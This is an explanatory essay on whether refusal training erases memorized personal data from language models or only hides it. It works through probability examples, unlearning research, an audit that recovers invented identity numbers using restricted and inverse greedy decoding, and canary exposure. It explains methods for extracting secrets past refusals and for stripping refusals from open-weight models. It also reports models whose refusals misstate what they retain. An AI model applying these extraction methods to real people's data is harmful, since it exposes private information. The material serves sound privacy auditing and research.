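# Whether refusal training removes memorized secrets or only hides them

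## Memorized strings, refusal training and what removal would mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from enormous collections of text. Much of that text is copied from the web, and it includes some people's home addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers. After training, a model can sometimes reproduce one of these strings exactly. Developers try to prevent this in more than one way. In *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in*, a page for ChatGPT users, OpenAI writes that it works to remove personal identifiers from its training data where it can, and that it trains its models "to decline when asked for private information about real people".

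Filtering the training data keeps a string out of the model. Refusal training happens later, when the model may have already memorized the string, and it may either remove the string or only make it unlikely to appear. The difference matters to anyone whose number was on a web page, because if the number is still in the model, someone who tries for longer than an ordinary user would, or who has a copy of the model, may be able to extract it.

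### How a string gets into a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, for which the most likely token after "once upon a" is "time". A separate procedure picks a token, the program appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Greedy decoding, the simplest procedure, always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same output. Many commercial chatbots instead draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers.

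Training sets these probabilities by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that largely make it up, so that the token that came next in each passage becomes more probable. Mostly this teaches general patterns. But when a string recurs often, each repetition reinforces the same continuation in the same context, until each token is close to certain given the ones before it. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), a study of how models acquire facts, the link between repetition and extractable memorization is the most widely corroborated finding in this literature, and larger models need fewer repetitions. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that models trained on data full of duplicates emitted ten times as many memorized tokens as models trained on deduplicated data. It also reports that memorization rises more than proportionally with repetition,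 so rare strings are seldom memorized. A number in the footer of a thousand pages is therefore far more likely to be memorized than one that appears on a single page.

Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a specific string because that string was in its training data. Extraction is getting the string out of the model by any means. Cooper and Grimmelmann reserve "extraction" for deliberate prompting, but the wider sense is more useful when an attacker may also retrain the model or look inside it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes memorization as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. A model can hold a string that a given test fails to extract, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that the string is absent.

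A successful attempt can also mislead, because a short match may be a common phrase or an echo of the prompt. Researchers therefore usually want a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 English words, before they infer memorization. A phone number is much shorter, but its digits are random, so a match can rule out coincidence if the tester also knows how often guessing alone would succeed.

### How developers train a model to decline

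Refusal training comes after the main training run and uses three methods, often in combination. In supervised training, developers supply requests paired with replies that decline them, and training adjusts the weights to make such replies more probable. Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same request, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a scoring program or set of rules rates them, and training makes high-scoring replies more common. Developers may write down the behavior they want beforehand. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes such a document, which OpenAI uses as a target for training and a standard for evaluation.

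All of these methods act on the visible reply, and its opening words usually settle whether the model refuses. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared Llama and Gemma chat models, token by token, with the same models before safety training and found the difference concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that most current methods still have this weakness. Both papers concern harmful instructions rather than private data, but the mechanism should carry over. A training example that declines to give a phone number opens with an apology and contains no digits, so it does little to directly change the model's predictions of which digit follows which.

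Preference training could train the model against the digits themselves if the rejected reply contained the real number. But the developer would need to know which numbers the model had memorized, and developers seldom know this for a model trained on a large part of the web.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that later training leaves memorized number strings intact. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) describes a model trained first on the Enron emails, a public archive from a bankrupt energy company, and then to follow instructions. Most of the personal data remained extractable. The paper suggests that instruction training partly overwrites email addresses, which resemble ordinary language, but not short, odd strings of digits. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the model was of an unusual kind that fills in blanks instead of writing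 from left to right. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2024) had already raised the general concern that a model trained on human preferences may still retain sensitive information it refuses to reveal. They doubted that such training would satisfy a legal duty to remove the information.

### One phone number, worked through

Suppose a model has memorized an invented ten-digit phone number, and its developer has then trained it to decline questions about it. Asked for the number, the model begins an actual answer, with words such as "The number is", only 0.1% of the time. Suppose also that each digit is one token and that, once those opening words are in place, each correct digit has a probability of 0.98 given the ones before it. The chance of the whole number is the product of the ten probabilities:

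0.98^10 ≈ 0.82

For an ordinary question, the opening words have to appear first:

0.001 × 0.82 ≈ 0.0008, or about once in 1,200 tries

Somebody guessing ten random digits would be right once in ten billion.

| Attempt | Chance per try | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.00000001% | 10 billion |
| Ordinary question | 0.08% | about 1,200 |
| Question with the opening words supplied | 82% | 1.2 |

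A developer who reports a refusal rate of 99.9% has measured how often the reply opens by declining. A second model with the same refusal training that never saw the number, and so gives each digit a probability of 0.1, would also have a refusal rate of 99.9%. The rate therefore can't show whether a model has memorized the number. Raising it to 99.99% through better refusal training multiplies the average number of ordinary questions needed to get an answer by ten, but leaves the 82% unchanged.

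The choice of decoding procedure can hide the fact that a model has memorized a secret. Under greedy decoding, the ordinary question produces a refusal every time, so a tester who tried nothing else would record perfect protection. If the tester supplies the opening words, greedy decoding prints the full number every time, because each correct digit is the most probable one. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, found a milder version of this in a real model, Pythia 12B. Greedy decoding missed a memorized passage because one of its tokens was only the second most probable, while random sampling reproduced the passage 16.2% of the time.

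Their formula also gives the probability that at least one of n tries succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − q)^n if each try succeeds with probability q. For the invented number and ordinary questions, an even chance takes about 850 tries and a 95% chance about 3,700. That many tries would be tedious by hand, but a script could make them easily unless the provider limits the number of queries. The attacker could also recognize the right answer fairly easily, because nearly all the replies are refusals, and of the few that begin to give a number, 82% give the correct one. Hayes and colleagues also point out that a phone number can be checked by outside means. Patil and colleagues count an attack as successful if the true answer is anywhere in a short list of candidates, reasoning that a number hidden among ten is hardly private.

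Whether a string counts as extractable also depends on the tester's threshold. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counts a string as extractable if its probability reaches a chosen threshold, and cites one in a thousand as a very conservative choice. The invented number's probability is just below that level when the tester asks an ordinary question, and about 800 times that level when the tester supplies the opening.

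The figure of 0.98 is made up, but it illustrates a reported behavior. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, reports that a model instructed to treat an answer as unknown still tends to complete it once part of the answer is present. The researchers therefore had to mask the answer before using that model's outputs to train another model.

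### Suppression, removal and the retrained model

The phone number in the example is suppressed. Suppression makes a string unlikely to appear in ordinary answers, but the model still encodes it. Removal changes the model so that it reveals no more about the string than a model that never trained on it would. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that these are different goals and that neither guarantees the other.

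To tell whether a secret was removed or only hidden, a tester can run the same attack on the refusing model and on a comparison model retrained without that data. When given the opening words, the refusing model produces the phone number 82% of the time, while the retrained model produces it about once in ten billion tries. The difference measures what the refusing model still holds. The retrained model can sometimes do better than chance. If it can work out the three-digit area code from the person's home town, its success rate rises to one in ten million, and a model that has lost the number should do about as well.

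Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state the requirement formally for unlearning, the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been in its training set. Let D be the training data and F the part to delete, the forget set. Training involves chance, so retraining on D without F yields a range of possible models, and the altered model has to be close to that range as a whole. One common version requires, for every possible outcome S,

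Pr[altered model gives S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model gives S] + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged, where ε and δ are small. If S is the event that the model prints the phone number after the opening words, and δ is zero, e^ε would have to be about eight billion.

Yoon and colleagues therefore class training in refusals or "I don't know" replies as policy, not unlearning. They add that a blanket refusal can score better than a retrained model on the usual tests, because these count any failure to produce the answer as success and a retrained model would sometimes guess correctly. Their two-sided condition is stricter than privacy requires, since a person who wants a number gone has no reason to care whether the model declines or guesses wrongly, so long as it reveals no more than the retrained model does.

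A fair comparison gives the same refusal training to a model that learned the secrets and one that did not. Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, did this with small open models. One model learned random codes before refusal training; the reference model was never trained on the codes but received the same refusal examples in the same order. To measure what remained, Sweeney checked how each true code ranked among 31 decoys, invented codes of the same form. A score of 0.5 means that the ranking carries no information, and 1.0 means perfect memorization. Scores below 0.5 also count as leaks, because a model that reliably ranks the true code last identifies it just as well, and this can happen when suppression is too strong.

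A model retrained without the string is an imperfect standard for judging removal. Retraining a large model is often prohibitively expensive, so many studies plant random strings, called canaries, in the training data and measure their exposure, a score for how highly the model ranks them. The comparison data must also exclude every copy of the string, and copies on the web are hard to find. Bogen and colleagues also note that a retrained model might still happen to produce a deleted phone number from what it has learned about numbers in general. Removal means only that the model is no better a source of the string than a model that never saw it. Whether the law requires this or accepts suppression is a separate question.

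### Who can run which attack

Privacy claims depend heavily on what access the attacker is assumed to have. Ordinary users have the lowest level, query access, which lets them send prompts and receive text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) worked with this level of access in *Extracting books from production language models* and could not see the model's probabilities. Filters may also screen prompts and replies. Some interfaces let users supply the opening words of a reply, and users can always repeat a question within the provider's limits.

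Customers with fine-tuning access can continue training a finished model on a smaller set of new examples. Developers use the same method to train models to refuse requests. OpenAI and Google have sold fine-tuning as a service for models whose weights they keep secret, and Thinking Machines offers it for open models. Cooper considers it well established that fine-tuning can make a model output text that it memorized in earlier training and that appears in neither the new examples nor the prompt.

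Whether further training brings back a suppressed secret can depend on what the new examples contain. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a small test model whose weights the researchers had edited to suppress a secret. One step of training on the secret itself brought it back, compared with two steps for the unedited model. That result is hard to interpret alone, because training on a string eventually teaches it to any model. But fifty steps of training on related text without the secret left the secret's probability below 0.3%. The edit differs from refusal training, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that all fine-tuning undoes suppression.

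Weight access means holding the model file. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. For a closed model, some of the company's staff have it, as does anyone who steals the file. People with the weights face no filters or query limits, can always supply the opening words, and can read the 0.98 directly without sampling any answers. They can also switch refusal off. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports attacks on five versions of the open model Qwen3-8B that were trained to refuse certain geography questions. The attacks cut refusal rates from at least 98.6% to at most 3.1%. Training designed to resist one family of attacks preserved much more refusal against that family, but the protection did not extend to other kinds.

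Finally, anyone who has the weights can read the model's intermediate calculations. These include hidden states, which are the lists of numbers the model computes at each layer for each token. A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a piece of information from hidden states, and it can work even when the model refuses to answer.

### Secret strings and general knowledge

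Some of the evidence on refusal concerns geography rather than phone numbers. The Qwen3-8B experiments also included models trained to refuse geography questions and, if an attacker disabled the refusal, to name a wrong place. When given a list of candidates that included the true answer, these models still chose it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model. This is strong evidence that the training left geographical knowledge in place. It is less clear how much of the score comes from knowing each fact and how much from knowing related facts that help eliminate the wrong candidates.

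General knowledge is hard to remove because many passages support the same fact, and deleting any one of them changes little. Yoon and colleagues ask what it would mean for a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France, and whether it should also lose the statement that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital.

Nobody can infer one person's phone number from another's, beyond an area code or a fixed format, so a model trained without the pages that contain the number has no basis for reconstructing the rest. In principle, a secret string like this can therefore be removed without losing anything else worth keeping. But some personal data can be inferred. A work email address often follows from a name and an employer, so a model may guess it without having seen it. Only a comparison with a model that never saw the address can distinguish such a guess from a leak.

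## Models trained to refuse questions about named people

A developer who receives a deletion request about one person can't easily retrain the model, and probably doesn't know which weights encode that person's details. Training the model to refuse questions about the person is much easier. Several research groups have tested this as an unlearning method, and their experiments directly check whether a model that has learned to refuse has also lost the data.

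### "I don't know" as an erasure method

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of this training in *TOFU*. They invented 200 authors, trained language models on 20 questions and answers about each, and tried to make the models forget some of the authors. One method trained the models to answer questions about those authors with replies such as "I don't know".

*On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) lists refusal training as one of three mainstream families of unlearning methods and gives its objective. For a question q about the person and a refusal r, training minimizes

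−log p(r | q)

which is the same as making the refusal more probable. The person's phone number or birthday appears nowhere in this expression. Its probability falls only because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one, so a more likely refusal leaves less for everything else.

The training also tends to make the model refuse questions about other people. Later work has focused largely on this side effect. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) adds a term that preserves the model's answers to other questions. *RULE* (2025) starts from refusal examples and uses reinforcement learning to extend the refusals to rephrased questions. Both additions affect which questions the model refuses, which is separate from what it still encodes.

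Maini and colleagues had already asked how anyone can know that information is no longer extractable from a model that always abstains when asked about a person. As a partial answer, they compared the probability of a paraphrased true answer with the average probability of several false answers written in the same style. They then compared the result with that of a model never trained on information about that person. They concluded that none of their four baseline methods unlearned effectively.

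### Refusals that name the person

*Learning to Refuse* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied real people instead of invented authors. Liu and colleagues took names from an existing question set, collected the summaries of the matching Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each person. After checks, 2,492 people remained. They then put the questions to Meta's LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and kept the 466 people about whom it answered at least 80% correctly. These people had nearly twice the average popularity of the rest. The test measures knowledge of facts such as nationality and awards, not the ability to reproduce a particular string, although Liu and colleagues describe the 466 as deeply memorized.

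About a tenth of the 466 people became the forget set, and the model was supposed to keep answering questions about the others. Each person's questions were split evenly between training and testing, so to score well, the model had to refuse questions it had not seen in training.

The method has two parts. First, each refusal includes the name of the person asked about, because a plain "I don't know" gives the model little basis for distinguishing protected people from everyone else. Second, contrastive augmentation takes a question written about one person and substitutes another person's name. If the new name belongs to a protected person, the training answer is a refusal. Otherwise, it is the original model's answer. The model therefore trains on similar questions, some refused and some answered, and only the name predicts which.

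Liu and colleagues measure success with a forget score, calculated on questions about the protected people:

forget score = 1 − (accuracy after training ÷ accuracy before training)

A retain score is the model's accuracy after training divided by its accuracy before, on questions about unprotected people. The table shows both as percentages for several versions of the method. "Fixed predictions" means training also penalized changes in the model's predictions about unprotected people, and "continued training" means it included correct answers to questions about them.

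| Refusal used | Safeguard for other people | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | None | 96.46 | 3.16 |
| Names the person | None | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| "I don't know" | Fixed predictions | 96.21 | 52.01 |
| Names the person | Fixed predictions | 93.69 | 67.82 |
| Names the person | Continued training | 81.06 | 76.25 |

The setting with the best average scored 93.69 and 67.82. It blocked nearly all correct answers about protected people, but also blocked about a third of the correct answers about everyone else. Contrastive augmentation made a modest difference, as the same setting scored 94.44 and 63.82 without it.

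The formula counts a refusal as forgetting. Suppose a model answered 90 of 100 questions correctly before training and answers 6 correctly afterwards, because it refuses the other 94. Its forget score is 1 − 6/90, or 93%. A second model was never trained on any text about these people but guesses 30 answers correctly, since a name often suggests a nationality. Its score is 1 − 30/90, or 67%, which is worse than the score of the first model, even though the first model may still have all of its knowledge about these people. The second row of the table shows the extreme case, a model with a perfect forget score that gives almost no correct answers about anybody.

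Liu and colleagues say they assume attackers who can only send queries. Their result supports the claim that ordinary questions about a listed person will usually fail, including questions the developer did not anticipate. It does not show that the person's data is gone, because they did not try to extract the refused answers in another way.

### Asking the same model differently

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, studied hazardous biology rather than personal data. They trained models to answer "I don't know", using the version of the method that preserves other answers. The models often gave that response when they had to write an answer, but their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same material stayed high.

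In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues started with a different unlearning method, which scrambles the model's hidden states on the chosen topic and which they judged to have erased the material. They then added "I don't know" training. The model refused 63% of the open questions, but it maintained its refusal after a mild follow-up question in only 26% of all cases. Refusal behavior was therefore poor evidence of what a model still knew, because one model refused despite still having the knowledge and another often withdrew its refusal although it had little left to reveal.

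The form of the output also matters for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) adapted the invented-author test to such a model. Unlearning methods that targeted only the final answer left substantial traces of the forgotten facts in the reasoning. Forcing the model to skip or shorten its reasoning could also make it give answers it had seemed to forget when reasoning normally.

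Tests of this kind need a baseline for what the attacker could have worked out without the model. In the geography experiments in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, a smaller model wrote lists of candidate answers, and the refusal-trained models usually picked the true answer when it was listed. Over all 159 questions, the refusal-trained models picked the true answer 83.7% of the time, while the smaller model's most common suggestion was right 85.2% of the time. The refusal-trained models still had the knowledge, but an attacker using this method would have gained nothing over using the smaller model alone.

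### An audit with invented private records

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, built their test from invented records, such as random identity numbers, that nobody could guess from general knowledge. They describe their work as the first systematic study of whether deleted private information can be recovered. Parii, van Osch and Sun (2025) had already proposed a benchmark for unlearning personal data in *Machine Unlearning of Personally Identifiable Information in Large Language Models*, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had reported shallow forgetting in privacy unlearning in *PrivUn*. But the audit by Hu and colleagues tests refusal training on secret strings in unusual detail.

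Hu and colleagues created 400 fictional people by pairing each of 20 first names with 20 different last names. Each person had a random birth year between 1975 and 2005, one of eight blood types, a six-character postcode in the Canadian format and a nine-digit social insurance number. The researchers phrased each question about these details in four ways, which produced 6,400 question-answer pairs. They trained two open models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, on the whole set until the models had memorized it. DeepSeek-7B reproduced the true answers word for word.

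They then chose some people and tried to make the models forget one attribute of each. The forget set had 20 people when the attribute was birth year or blood type, and five when it was postcode or insurance number. Ten times as many other people served as examples of what the model should keep. One of the five erasure methods trained the model to refuse. Hu and colleagues call it preference optimization, after earlier papers, although it is ordinary supervised training on refusals and on the answers to be kept. The other four lowered the probability of the true answer.

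The audit leaves out two easier approaches, instructing the model not to answer and changing how it picks tokens. Neither changes the weights, so anyone who has the model can undo them.

#### How restricted greedy decoding works

Hu and colleagues attack the refusal-trained model with a method they call restricted greedy decoding. The auditor gives the model the question and the beginning of the answer, up to where the secret would start. At each step, the program picks the most probable token that could belong in that position. For a Canadian postcode, it considers only letters in the first position, only digits in the second, and so on.

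Suppose that after "her postcode is" a refusal-trained model gives 95% of the probability to words such as "private", 4% to the correct first letter and 1% to the other 25 letters together. Greedy decoding would print "private", but greedy decoding restricted to letters would print the correct one. It would still print the correct letter if training had made every letter a thousand times less likely, because only how the letters rank by probability matters. Refusal examples contain no postcodes, so training on them is unlikely to change that ranking.

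#### What the scores mean

Each attribute has its own error score, from 0 for a perfect answer to 1 for the worst. For birth years, the score is the number of years the answer is off by, capped at 20 and divided by 20. For blood types, it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The postcode score is the share of the six characters that are wrong. The score for insurance numbers is the number of single-digit changes, insertions or deletions needed to correct the answer, divided by nine.

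The table gives the average errors for the refusal-trained models, next to the score that random guessing would earn under these rules.

| Attribute | Random guess | DeepSeek-7B, ordinary answer | DeepSeek-7B, restricted greedy | Qwen3-8B, ordinary answer | Qwen3-8B, restricted greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Blood type | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
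| Postcode | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Insurance number | about 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

These figures are the average size of the errors, not the share of people the attack got wrong. An error of 0.03 for birth years means that the recovered years were off by about seven months on average (0.03 × 20 = 0.6 years), not that the attack identified the exact year for 97% of the people. The error equals the share of wrong answers only for blood types, where each answer is either right or wrong. The attack on DeepSeek-7B gave the correct blood type for 90% of the questions.

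The drop from 0.82 to 0.03 also overstates the effect of the attack. A refusal contains no year, so the scoring rule gives it the maximum error of 1, about twice that of a random guess. Hu and colleagues define the amount recovered as the ordinary error minus the error under attack, which is 0.79 here. About 0.33 of that comes from scoring a refusal as worse than a guess. The remaining 0.46 is the attack's improvement over a random guess, which is nearly the largest the scale allows.

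Refusal training had not fully stopped DeepSeek-7B from revealing postcodes and insurance numbers even before the attack. Its ordinary error of 0.47 on postcodes means that about half the characters were right, compared with about 7% from guessing. Qwen3-8B is the clearer case, because its ordinary answers contained no correct postcode characters, which would count as perfect forgetting on the usual tests. Restricted greedy decoding then recovered 70% of the characters.

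On DeepSeek-7B, the insurance numbers were the hardest to recover, with an average error of 0.33, or three corrections in nine digits. If exactly three digits were wrong and the attacker did not know which, about 61,000 numbers would be possible, down from a billion before the attack. Results for individual people can also differ widely from the average. In one example that Hu and colleagues print, the attack recovered an invented person's entire insurance number from the refusal-trained model.

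These results undercut any claim that a model's refusal to give out a person's data shows the data has been erased. They do not contradict OpenAI's narrower statement to ChatGPT users that it trains its models to decline such requests, because that statement covers only the models' replies, not the data they encode.

### When the least likely answer is the true one

The other four methods in the audit act on the secret itself. Gradient ascent does the same calculation as ordinary training but moves the weights in the opposite direction, making the recorded answer less probable. Two variants also try to protect the rest of the model. One continues ordinary training on the answers to be kept, and the other penalizes changes in the model's predictions for them. Gradient ascent and its two variants all seemed to work well in ordinary answers. Their error scores were often above 0.8, and many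 of the replies were nonsense, such as one digit repeated many times.

Hu and colleagues suspected that the training had overshot, making the true digits too improbable. A model that has no information about a digit should rank the true one anywhere from first to tenth. If training always pushes it to last place, that position reveals the digit. Inverse greedy decoding exploits this by picking the least probable character at each step, with the same opening and allowed characters as restricted greedy decoding. For the same reason, Sweeney's decoy test counts a true code that always ranks last as a leak.

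For the variant that penalizes changed predictions, inverse greedy decoding reduced the error on postcodes from 1.00 in ordinary answers to about 0.03. Hu and colleagues describe this as recovering up to 97% of the postcodes, but the figure must refer to characters, because with only five people and 20 questions, no whole number of postcodes comes to 97%.

More training made the problem worse. As Hu and colleagues continued gradient ascent while also training on the answers to be kept, the error in ordinary answers rose but the error under inverse greedy decoding fell. A developer who measured only the error in ordinary answers would have seen steady progress. Some faster training settings did defeat the attack, but they also destroyed much of the model's ability to answer questions about anyone else.

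The fifth method, negative preference optimization, was more resistant to both decoding methods, which recovered little. The model tended to give plausible wrong values instead. This training also lowers the probability of the true answer, but its effect weakens once the answer is much less likely than it was in the original model. This is probably why the true characters do not become the least likely ones.

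Hu and colleagues take the model's birth-year error of 0.55 as a sign that the erasure was incomplete. This is weak evidence, because random guessing gives an error of 0.49 and a model that had never seen the data could easily reach 0.55. Their postcode evidence is stronger. They had the model list its most probable postcodes and measured how close the best one came to the truth. With lists of ten or more, the best candidate was consistently closer than the best of an equal number of random postcodes. The insurance numbers gave a similar result. Some information had therefore survived, although an attacker would still have to work out which candidate was closest to the truth.

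Hu and colleagues also tried quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Others' earlier experiments had found that it could bring back general knowledge after unlearning, but it did little by itself for the invented records. After plain gradient ascent, the errors for birth years and insurance numbers stayed at 1.00 and 0.87 whether the weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. Quantization could even make extraction harder. For the variant that continued training on the answers to be kept, the error of inverse greedy decoding on insurance numbers rose from 0.16 with 16-bit weights to 0.82 with 4-bit weights, perhaps because coarse rounding blurs the tiny differences among very unlikely digits. The test did not include the refusal-trained model, so it does not show whether quantization weakens refusal.

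### Guessing, small samples and the source of the secrets

To show how a model without the data would perform, Hu and colleagues trained another copy of DeepSeek-7B on all the records except those in the forget set. This retrained model scored around chance. Inverse greedy decoding left its score unchanged for postcodes and insurance numbers, lowered it slightly for blood types and raised it slightly for birth years. But Hu and colleagues did not report its score under restricted greedy decoding, the attack they used on the refusal-trained model.

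This gap is less serious than it looks. The retrained model had learned the answer format from data on hundreds of other people, so it should already reply with a made-up value in the right form. Supplying the opening words and limiting the characters should therefore change little. The values were also random, so a model that had not seen them could beat guessing only by luck. A stricter comparison would have given the retrained model the same refusal training, as Sweeney did with random codes. That would probably not have changed the result, because the refusals contain none of the secrets.

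Five people are too few to estimate a recovery rate. The four questions about each person share an answer, so the 20 postcode questions are closer to five observations than 20, and a different five people might have given a noticeably different error. The small sample matters much less for the conclusion that the secrets were still there. A random guess would match a whole postcode about once in 17.6 million tries, so luck can't explain answers that are right in most positions for several people.

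It is harder to judge how far the result applies to data memorized from the web, because the test made extraction easier in some respects. The models learned the records in a late, concentrated round of training, with 30 passes over the data and four phrasings of each question, so they saw every secret about 120 times. A model might have seen a phone number from an old web page only a few times. The auditor also supplied the exact sentence opening used in that training, whereas someone looking for the phone number would usually not know the words that came before it.

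In one respect, the audit favors the developer, because Hu and colleagues trained the model to refuse questions about the very records they later tried to recover. A commercial chatbot's refusal training covers private information in general. If training aimed at a particular record leaves it in place, general training is unlikely to remove it, except perhaps as a side effect of the much larger amount of training involved. The audit's exact error scores probably do not carry over to commercial models, but the reason refusal training failed to remove the records should, since refusals contain no digits wherever the model learned the number.

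Hu and colleagues also chose their training settings by how wrong the ordinary answers were and how well the model kept its other knowledge, without selecting for resistance to attack. A developer who tested each version with restricted greedy decoding might find settings that leave less of the secret in the model. The developer could lower the probability of the secret and teach the refusal as two separate goals, as *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* does for models that also take images. The gradient ascent results suggest that lowering the probability too aggressively can backfire.

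### Who could run these attacks

Hu and colleagues reasonably assume that an auditor has the weights and knows which erasure method the developer used. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) argues that checking a model's outputs gives the weakest assurance, because a model can pass such checks while information about the deleted data remains in its internal activity. A regulator or customer verifying a claim of erasure would therefore need more access than an ordinary user has.

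The assumption about the attacker is most realistic for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one could run the audit's attacks, which don't require further training or reading hidden states.

A user of a closed model might be able to approximate restricted greedy decoding, the attack that works on refusal-trained models, with query access alone. The provider's interface would have to let users both begin the model's reply and restrict it to certain characters. Hu and colleagues did not test any commercial service, and a provider could refuse such combinations or screen the output for personal data. Restricted greedy decoding needs only the most likely character of the permitted type, so it seems more feasible outside a laboratory than inverse greedy decoding, which needs the probabilities of the least likely characters. An ordinary chat interface does not reveal those probabilities.

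## Canaries: random strings planted in training data

Hu and colleagues could tell how much of a secret had survived because they had invented it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) had used planted secrets earlier, in *The Secret Sharer*. They added random strings to training data and measured how strongly language models memorized them. They called the strings canaries, after the birds that once warned coal miners of gas. Their measurement doesn't require the model to print the secret, so it also works on a model that refuses to.

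### How exposure is calculated

The tester starts with a sentence that contains a blank, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits. After filling the blank at random, the tester adds the sentence to the training data, once or many times, and trains the model. The tester then computes the probability that the model gives to the same sentence with each of the billion possible numbers in the blank, and sorts the numbers from most to least probable. The planted number's place in this list is its rank, and its exposure is

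exposure = log2(number of possible strings) − log2(rank)

For nine digits, the first term is about 29.9. A planted number at rank 1 therefore has an exposure of 29.9 bits, and one at rank 1,000 has 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits.

| Rank of the planted number | Exposure (bits) | Chance that a number never planted ranks this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 1 in a million |
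| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 1 in a thousand |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0 | certain |

Each additional bit halves the number of candidates an attacker has to try. An attacker who works down the model's list finds a number ranked 1,000th on the thousandth guess, whereas random guessing would take 500 million tries on average. The last column gives the guessing baseline that tests on real data often lack. Because the number is random, a model that never trained on it could rank it anywhere.

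A string's raw probability is a poor measure of memorization. Carlini and colleagues point out that any decent model of English assigns a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to a string of unrelated words, even if it trained on the second and not the first. Ranking the canary against other strings of the same form avoids this problem.

Computing a billion probabilities is slow, so testers usually estimate the rank. They can compare the canary with a random sample of decoys, as Sweeney did with 31, but a test of that size can't show more than log2(32) = 5 bits. They can also fit a curve to the decoys' scores and extrapolate, but this can give estimates above the true maximum of 29.9 bits.

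Carlini and colleagues found that a small model trained for many passes on five megabytes of financial news ranked a nine-digit canary first out of a billion possibilities, although the data contained only one copy. In another run, on a tenth of the data, exposure reached 3 bits after one pass and 8 after three. Differential privacy, the training method later used for VaultGemma, cut the estimated exposure from 31.0 bits to 3.2 or less.

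They also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on a billion word sequences. The model showed no sign of memorizing a canary that occurred once, and even 10,000 copies raised exposure to only about 10 bits. This is an early case of a developer supporting a privacy claim by measuring what a model had memorized, which is better evidence than a count of harmless replies.

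High exposure doesn't always mean an attacker can extract the string. Carlini and colleagues wrote a search program that builds candidate strings piece by piece, starting with the most probable beginnings. With about a billion possible canaries, it always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31. The sharp boundary makes sense because the search returns the string the model ranks first. An attacker who can check guesses by other means could succeed at a lower exposure, since at 20 bits there are only about a thousand phone numbers to try.

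### Why exposure can stay high when a model refuses

Even without refusal training, a model can assign a secret a higher probability than any alternative and still not print it. In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, the canary was about 15 times as likely as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. The canary began with 2, but the most probable first digit after "The random number is" was 0. That probability was spread over the hundred million numbers that begin with 0, none of which was as likely as the canary. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable digit at each step, would have started with 0 and printed a wrong number.

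Refusal training widens the gap between what a model ranks highly and what it prints. If the training makes every nine-digit number a thousand times less likely as a reply to a question, the numbers' ranking doesn't change and exposure is still 29.9 bits. The tester can also skip the question and score the number in its original sentence, where the model may not tend to refuse.

A model can refuse to reveal a secret that it still has memorized. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* reports that models without any safety training give far fewer harmful answers when the tester makes their replies begin with a refusal. The models then continue the reply as refusals usually continue. This doesn't change their weights, so the same model could still rank a memorized number as more likely than the alternatives.

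Exposure falls if training makes the true number less likely than the other candidates, but it is misleading at the bottom of the scale. A canary ranked last has an exposure of zero, which looks like perfect protection, yet an attacker can find the number by picking the least likely candidate, as in Hu and colleagues' attack on gradient ascent. A careful tester should therefore plant many canaries and check that their ranks are spread out like those of strings the model never saw, with about half of the canaries having an exposure above 1 bit.

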